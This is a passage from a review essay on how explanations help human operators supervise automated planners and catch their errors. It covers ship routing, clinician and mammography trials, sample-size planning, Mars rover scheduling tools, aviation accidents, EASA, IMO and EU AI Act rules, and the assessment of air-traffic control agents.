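|---|---|---|
| "Route C: waves of 4.4 metres at 14:00, limit 4.0" | The wave forecast for that place and time, and the ship's limit | Whether the forecast is right |
| "This turn passes the ferry at 900 metres" | The radar's own prediction | Whether the ferry will hold its course |
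| "Wave height 0.42, distance 0.31, traffic 0.27" | Nothing on the chart or radar | Whether any input is right, and whether the choice follows from them |

The operator can confirm the wave limit in seconds if the display links to the right part of the forecast. She cannot check the feature weights this way, which score how much each input influenced the result. A weight of 0.42 for wave height may seem reasonable to her, but it would seem just as reasonable if the forecast were two days old. She can check the weights in a cost function if the display restates them as how much extra time the system accepts for a given gain in safety, which she can compare with company policy.

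Even with the wave limit, the operator can check only part of the planner's decision. She can confirm why it excluded route C, but not that route A is the best of the remaining routes. If she and the planner use the same forecast, comparing their readings can show only that one of them misread it. To check the forecast itself, she needs a second source, such as another forecast or a report from a nearby ship.

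Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's answers easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 731 online participants across five studies solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. Some explanations highlighted the AI's path through the maze, and checking that path for errors was easier than searching the whole maze. With difficult mazes, participants who saw these explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. Larger rewards for accuracy also reduced over-reliance.

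These results challenge the view that explanations always encourage people to agree, but they fit Fok and Weld's argument well. The trade-off can be written as a condition. Checking is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

where p is the probability that the proposal is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the loss avoided and C is the cost of checking in time and attention. An explanation can raise q or lower C. A more reliable planner lowers p. When an adviser's accuracy rises from 65% to 90%, p falls from 0.35 to 0.10, so a check has to cost less than a third as much to remain equally worthwhile. This may be why the participants of Gegoff and colleagues caught fewer errors by the reliable adviser. An operator has professional duties that a student lacks, but she also has other ships to watch.

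*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) describes a similar experiment, a restaurant game in which players ran a kitchen and tried to deliver three meals on time. An adviser suggested each next step, and about 15% of its suggestions were deliberately bad. One group saw only the step, such as "Chop the tomato." Another saw the step with its immediate subgoal, "Chop the tomato for the salad meal." A third saw a causal explanation that listed every meal that might use the tomato.

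All three groups, each made up of 15 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, followed good advice at similarly high rates. The group that saw subgoals avoided more of the bad advice, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two games. In a final game without the adviser, people who had seen subgoals also tended to deliver the meals with less delay.

The type of error planted in the experiment probably helped. Das and colleagues created bad suggestions by swapping a needed step for one that belonged to a later meal, so the subgoal, which named the meal, revealed exactly what was wrong. It would not have exposed a mistake in the soup's cooking time. Similarly, the explanation "turning to starboard for the ferry" could help a supervisor notice that the planner has reacted to the wrong ship, but not that its position report for the right ship is old. Developers should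 therefore test an explanation against several kinds of error, including some it was not designed to reveal.

The uncrewed-vehicle experiments suggest that giving operators the information to check a recommendation is not enough. The high-transparency charts contained what participants needed to find a missed hazard, but they had to compare several symbols on two parts of the screen, and they accepted many wrong recommendations. A program could make that comparison and report "hazard on path not included in calculation". Where software can detect a mismatch, developers should have it alert the operator, so that the operator can concentrate on problems the software cannot detect.

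### Trials with clinicians

Medicine has larger trials with qualified professionals than route planning does. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause, sometimes with advice from an AI model. Some received advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia because a patient was old. The explanations were heat maps that marked the parts of a chest X-ray the model had relied on.

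| Advice | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial was large enough that a benefit of ten points is unlikely. A clinician could in principle have noticed that the heat map marked an irrelevant area, but a heat map does not show whether the diagnosis follows from what it marks. In this respect it is more like a list of feature weights than a wave limit, so the result supports Fok and Weld's argument without proving it. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, with no patient in front of them.

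Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. With wrong ones, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the very experienced. The trial did not test explanations, but it does show that experience only partly protects people from bad advice. It also shows that students' results may exaggerate how often a senior officer would miss an error.

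### How many operators a trial needs

Suppose that operators catch 50% of wrong routes with the current display, and a developer hopes that a new explanation will raise this to 70%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (the power of the test) and a 5% risk of a false positive in either direction. If every judgement is independent, the number of judgements of wrong routes needed in each group is

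n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 91

Researchers can collect several judgements from each operator, but these are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If each operator judges m system errors, and the correlation between one operator's judgements is ρ, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For six errors and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so each group needs about 181 judgements, or 31 operators.

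| Errors shown to each operator | Factor | Operators per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 91 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 43 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 31 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 30 | 6.8 | 21 |

Each added error reduces the required number of operators by less than the one before. With a correlation of 0.2, an experiment needs at least 19 operators per group, however many errors it includes.

Two groups of 31 make 62 operators, more than any of the practitioner studies described earlier had. Those studies had four marine officers, six drone pilots, seven officer students, 19 navigators, 24 army aviators and 34 navigators. If researchers split the largest sample into two groups of 17 and showed everyone six errors, they could reliably detect an improvement from 50% to about 76%, but would often miss a smaller one. With only the four officers, they could not reliably detect even a rise from 50% to 100%.

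Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to recruit enough experts while keeping good experimental control. But two online studies described earlier reached 48 and 66 seafarers, although not all of the 66 were officers. An online experiment with recorded encounters and seeded errors could therefore come close to the required number. Participants would not face the pressure of working on a bridge, but the experiment could rule out explanations that do not help even in favourable conditions.

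Researchers can recruit fewer operators by having each one use both displays. This within-subject design compares each person with herself, so differences in how careful people are don't affect the comparison. Under the same assumptions, if each operator sees three errors with each display, the study needs about 25 operators in total instead of 62. With six errors per display, it needs about 13, although the formula is only approximate for samples that small.

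The saving depends on operators not carrying what they learn from one display to the other. An operator who finds an old position report thanks to the new display may start looking for old reports on the other display too, which would hide the benefit. Researchers should use different encounters for the two displays and vary their order. Tatasciore and colleagues did both, and their participants still improved from the first block of missions to the last. The total would also rise if the explanation helped some operators much more than others.

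### Making errors rare enough

An operator who has just seen several bad proposals is probably more alert than one who has seen none for a month. The adviser was wrong in roughly 10% to 35% of cases in the uncrewed-vehicle, restaurant and mammography experiments, and the truck-routing experiment used three faulty advisers and one perfect one. In most of these experiments, participants were also told to expect mistakes. They may therefore have caught a larger share of the errors than operators would in real work.

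Experiments with realistic error rates take a long time. To show an operator six wrong routes, a researcher needs 24 encounters if a quarter of proposals are wrong, 60 if a tenth are wrong, and 600 if one in a hundred is wrong. At five minutes per encounter, those sessions would last 2, 5 and 50 hours.

A researcher could instead show each operator a long run of sound proposals followed by a single error. This comes closest to the situation that matters on a ship, but each person provides only one useful judgement, so the trial needs 91 operators per group. A shipping company could collect such judgements gradually by planting one wrong route in each officer's regular simulator training, but the officers would learn that errors occur, which might make them more watchful in the simulator than at sea.

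A smaller trial could vary the error rate as well as the explanation. If an explanation helps operators catch more errors when a quarter of proposals are wrong but not when a tenth are, it will probably not help when one in a thousand is wrong. The developer would then have good reason to put the remaining effort into automatic checks of the planner's inputs.

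## Field use, accident investigations and official requirements

The fullest published record of automated planners in daily use comes from planetary missions. Operators on these missions usually have hours to review a plan, but they cannot quickly correct a plan that is already running, because a signal takes many minutes to reach Mars. Accident reports describe crews who misunderstood what the automation was doing, some for only a few minutes and one for more than a day.

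### Why an activity is missing from a rover's schedule

NASA's Perseverance rover has worked on Mars since February 2021. A scheduler on the ground, called Copilot, places the day's activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves one that it has already placed. If an activity does not fit, Copilot leaves it out, and the science planners want to know why. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, describe Crosscheck, a tool that finds the reason in three steps:

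1. It reruns the scheduler with only some of the higher-priority activities, halving the range each time, until it finds the earliest point at which the missing activity no longer fits. For a plan with 64 activities, this takes about six reruns.
2. It works out when each constraint would allow the activity to run. If every constraint allows some time, it checks whether each pair has a time in common, then each group of three, and so on. It stops at the smallest group that has none.
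3. If all the constraints do share some time, it checks the limits on the whole plan, such as the minimum battery charge and the rover's sleep periods.

If a photograph must start between 10:00 and 11:00 but must also follow a drive that ends at 11:30, Crosscheck lists both constraints, and the planner can then widen the time window or move the drive. An explanation that listed only one would be puzzling, because either constraint is easy to meet alone. In realistic plans, the largest group of conflicting constraints contained three, so the explanations stay short.

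Energy shortages are harder to explain because many activities contribute to them. Crosscheck lists the earlier activities by the energy they used. In one example, heating the rover's driving mechanisms took about 836,000 joules and heating its arm 583,000, while a smaller activity took 4,200. A planner can see immediately that moving the smaller activity would barely reduce the shortage.

The list can also include an activity that is not to blame. If the battery filled up after an activity ran, the energy that activity used no longer matters, but the activity stays on the list. A planner who relied on the list could therefore move an activity for no benefit, even though every figure in it is accurate. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged this problem and planned to correct it.

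In weekly test sessions, the science planners could usually tell from Crosscheck's short notes what they needed to change. Some found terms such as "valid intervals" unfamiliar, and planners had to know that Copilot works in order of priority before they could understand everything on the screen. This fits the finding that new concepts slow readers down. The evidence is informal and comes from the people who built the tool, who did not report how often planners chose a change that worked.

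### Letting the rover revise its own schedule

In October 2023, the mission began using a planner on board the rover that adjusts the schedule during the day. Activities on an earlier rover, Curiosity, had on average finished 28% sooner than predicted, and a fixed schedule wastes the leftover time. According to Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, the onboard planner revises the schedule about 16 times a day, and by December 2025 it had carried out more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days.

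Operators approve the conditions for these revisions, including which activities may run, in what time windows and in what order, but not each revision. They therefore have to understand a range of possible schedules beforehand and work out afterwards which one the rover followed. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools for this. Before the plan leaves Earth, a simulator built from the rover's own software predicts how the rover's day will go, and a tool called Crosscheck explains failures. Once data arrive from Mars, a dashboard shows how the schedule changed. Another program copies the original plan and fills in the actual times, so the teams can read the outcome in a familiar format.

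Connell and colleagues found that agreeing on the new process and earning trust in the system were often harder than developing the software. They also warn that extra capabilities can make software worse by adding to operators' mental load. The rover accepts more complex constraints than the planning tools let operators enter. This restriction limits what the planner can do, but it also reduces how much operators have to follow.

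The Mars 2020 mission restricted its new planner at first, according to Waldram (2025) in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*. The planner could start activities earlier or later but had to keep them in order. The mission later let it reorder activities and add optional ones. More than 150 staff attended training sessions, which contained over ten hours of material. For about the first six months, the operations team also included a specialist in the planner, who helped colleagues interpret its behaviour.

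Between the rollout and January 2025, the mission recorded 159 anomaly reports. Of these, 25 concerned the new system, and six of those 25 involved activities that failed. No anomaly in that period made the team return to the old method. Waldram adds that staff caught far more of the problems on the ground than on Mars.

This is good evidence that experts can supervise this kind of planner for years. It cannot show how much the explanations contributed, because the mission introduced them together with training, simulation and a cautious rollout, and no comparable team worked without the explanations. The number of anomaly reports also depends on what people noticed.

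### A Mars route from a vision-language model

The drivers of NASA's Perseverance Mars rover normally plan its route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For two drives in December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Anthropic's Claude models choose the waypoints from orbital images and terrain-slope data. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

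The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made only minor changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. In a narrow corridor between sand ripples, for example, the drivers divided the route more precisely than the model had, because photographs taken from the ground gave them a clearer view than the orbital images. The model had not seen the ground photographs, so even a faithful explanation of its waypoints could not have mentioned what those photographs showed. The drivers found the improvement by comparing the route with a separate source of information, much as seafarers compare a suggested route with their own weather data.

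Anthropic sells the model, so its claim that the changes were minor needs independent confirmation. So does the engineers' estimate that the method will halve planning time. Two successful drives are also weak evidence of reliability, because a planner whose routes failed half the time would still complete two in a row one time in four.

JPL has an explanation tool, Caspian, for a different part of the drive, when the rover's own navigation software chooses a path around obstacles between waypoints. Caspian replays these choices with black lines for the paths the rover considered and pale blue lines for its wheel tracks. According to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, this shows the drivers why the rover chose one path over the others. But drivers still have to infer from the terrain what was wrong with the rejected paths, because the lines show only the options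 and the track taken. The replay comes after the drive, so it can improve only later plans.

### Planning for the Moon and at sea

SHERPA is the planning tool for NASA's VIPER rover, the basis for the simulated rover described earlier. Balaban, Booth and colleagues report in *SHERPA* (2025) that mission staff used the tool to compare 88 possible landing sites. For each site, the tool generated the best plan it could find, then simulated that plan many times with varied driving speeds, power use and communication failures. Decision makers received figures for each plan's scientific output and robustness to disruption.

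Users can change SHERPA's plans by adding a place to visit, reshaping an area for scientific work or altering the condition that triggers a backup plan. They can then rerun the simulations to see what the change would make worse, which answers many "why not?" questions without a written explanation. But Ho and colleagues argue that SHERPA's algorithmic framing may not be directly useful to scientists, who think in terms of scientific goals.

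Balaban and colleagues state that SHERPA greatly reduced the planning team's workload, but they give no measurements. The tool has not yet guided a rover on the Moon. NASA has contracted Blue Origin to deliver the VIPER rover to the Moon in late 2027. That delivery depends on an earlier flight of the same type of lander, which will probably be delayed until the second half of 2027, according to a 2026 assessment in the newsletter Moon Monday.

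There is much less public evidence from supervised ships. The container ship *Yara Birkeland* has sailed along the Norwegian coast since 2022, and the small passenger ferry *Estelle* began service in Stockholm in 2023. Both started with people on board to supervise the automation. There appears to be no public record for either ship of how often supervisors overrode a manoeuvre or whether the display helped them decide.

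### Three accidents in which crews misread the automation

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995 on its way from Bermuda to Boston. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose soon after departure. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without correcting for wind and current, and the autopilot steered by those estimates for more than a day. The ship was about 17 miles off course when it grounded. The receiver had given a brief audible alarm and displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, in small letters.

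In its 1997 report, the NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, inadequate training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. The display was accurate but easy to miss. A message such as "No satellite position for 30 hours" would probably have been harder to overlook. But an officer who failed to act on other signs might have ignored the message too, and investigators cannot test whether a different display would have changed the outcome.

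Asiana Airlines Flight 214 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in July 2013, and three passengers died. The pilot had selected an autopilot mode unsuited to the approach, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back. This put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed. The pilots did not notice in time that they were flying too slowly.

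The NTSB's 2014 report attributes the accident mainly to how the crew handled and monitored the approach. Contributing factors included the complexity of the automatic systems, their inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, and crew fatigue. The cockpit displays showed both the mode and the falling speed, but the pilots did not understand what the mode meant. This suggests that an explanation during training might have helped. They may not have read one during the last minute of the approach, when they had already missed the speed.

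Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor indicated that the Boeing 737 MAX was pitched dangerously high relative to the airflow. In response, an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found in its 2019 report that the flight manuals and the pilots' training had not covered MCAS. An alert that should have warned that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work.

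The case for an explanation is less clear here than it looks, because another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the day before. They did not know about MCAS either, but they switched off the electric trim, which stopped the nose-down commands, and completed the flight. A crew could therefore recover without knowing the reason for the behaviour, though this does not show that every crew would. An explanation drawn only from the calculation would also have repeated the sensor's error by reporting that the nose was too high. Comparing the two sensors would have been more useful because it would have exposed the wrong input.

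In all three accidents, the automation was already acting, rather than proposing a plan that the crew had time to refuse. Accident reports also leave out the voyages and flights on which a crew noticed a small label and corrected the problem, so they cannot show how often such labels work. The reports are most useful as a source of realistic errors for simulator trials, such as a position that has silently become an estimate.

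### Aviation guidance on explanations

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists explainability as one of seven main challenges in certifying that products using machine learning meet official safety requirements. The behavior of these products depends largely on data rather than written instructions, so an inspector can learn less from reading the program than with conventional software.

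The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the most detailed official advice on explanations for operators. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist a person and systems that work with one as part of a team. It treats explanations for end users separately from those for developers and investigators. A company that applies for approval should:

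- determine which outputs need an explanation
- present the explanation clearly and unambiguously
- make it relevant enough for the user to judge whether the decision is appropriate
- choose the level of detail to suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise
- choose when it appears according to how urgent the situation is
- let the user ask for more detail
- ensure that the explanation is valid

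These objectives agree well with the research on operators, especially the aim of helping the user judge the decision rather than simply trust it. However, they leave the difficult choices to the applicant. For example, an applicant could meet the objective on detail with a 20-word note or a full page, if the evidence supported that choice.

The concept paper is guidance, not law. In late 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The paper concerns machine learning, so it would not apply to a conventional route planner with hand-written rules for scoring routes, even though the planner's users may need the same explanation.

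### Rules for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been developing a code for maritime autonomous surface ships. The timetable it agreed in June 2025 scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in May 2026, followed by a period of gathering experience and then a mandatory code that would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

A joint working group of three IMO committees agreed on the main principles of human oversight while the code was being drafted. Every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary.

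A master on shore with a working control link could stop a bad turn only after recognising that it was bad. The code is goal-based, meaning it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves much of the method to developers and the authorities that approve their designs. An authority could therefore ask for trials with deliberately introduced errors as evidence that supervision works, but the principle of a responsible master does not by itself require them.

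### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Two articles of the EU AI Act (2024) directly concern explanations for operators. The first, Article 13, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's capabilities, accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 13 does not require every system to explain every decision.

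Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act is unusual among laws in mentioning this bias, but it does not specify how a provider should show that supervisors can resist it.

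These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had entered into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

Most of the Act's provisions do not apply directly to products covered by the EU's civil aviation regulation or its Marine Equipment Directive, which are both listed in Section B of Annex I. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws. The requirements in Articles 13 and 14 would therefore reach a company that builds a certified collision avoidance system only through later aviation or marine rules, which could adapt them.

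Some route planners may be covered by neither the Marine Equipment Directive nor the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The Directive covers equipment that international conventions require ships to carry and authorities to approve, which probably excludes an optional program that suggests fuel-saving routes. The Act's own list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic but does not mention shipping. The maker of such a program might therefore have no legal duty under the Act to help navigators interpret its routes, even though a poor route could endanger a ship.

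None of these texts sets a length for explanations or a threshold they must meet. EASA comes closest to specifying content, but it describes what an explanation should enable the user to do, not which facts it must contain. A fixed list of facts or a word limit would be easier to check but would suit some tasks badly. But without a threshold, two developers could claim to meet the same objective with very different evidence.

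### Grading an agent as a trainee controller

Professional assessment is a way to judge complex work without a numerical pass mark. The air traffic service NATS gives its trainees a basic course based on the UK regulator's requirements. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted this course to assess Hawk and Falcon, the Project Bluebird agents whose displays controllers had also reviewed.

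Each agent controlled three simulated half-hour exercises that it had not been able to practise. Instructors watched each exercise and wrote a report on it, grading every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then read the reports together and gave a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The assessor looks for repeated mistakes and flaws in technique, and no fixed number of errors leads to failure. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

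The table shows which competencies the assessor graded as satisfactory.

| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The developers revised Hawk in response to the instructors' comments, for example by having it identify conflicts earlier. Some of the improvement in its grades may be specific to the exercises, because the second round seems to have reused the three from the first. Three exercises are also a small sample of the traffic a controller handles.

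To check whether instructors agreed, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them grade each of 19 runs by agents and human trainees. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.64, far higher than chance would produce. The instructors were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees, though they could still reasonably disagree about a single run.

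The safety grades are the most relevant to explanations. Neither agent let aircraft come closer than the minimum separation of five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. They still failed because the course requires a controller to *ensure* separation, so aircraft must stay safely apart even if the controller gives no further instructions and the wind changes or a pilot responds late. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation.

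Suppose an agent clears an aircraft to climb and explains, "Passes the other aircraft at seven miles, minimum five." Even if tests correctly found the prediction accurate and the explanation faithful, an instructor could reject the clearance because a stronger wind might reduce the distance to four miles. To expose that weakness, the explanation would have to state how much the prediction could change before the aircraft lost separation.

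Tests of explanations need an expert standard for whether the decision itself was good, and judgments of competence provide one. Researchers could also use the clearances that instructors marked as unsafe as realistic errors in these tests, instead of inventing mistakes.

The assessment does not judge explanations. Carvell and colleagues left communication and human factors out of its scope, and the agents sent their instructions through software instead of by radio. An agent could pass in every assessed competency and still give its supervisor a misleading reason, or none. Instructors could grade explanations the way they grade controlling, with hidden exercises, written evidence and a check of how well they agree with each other. They would also need to measure whether the supervisor caught the agent's mistakes.
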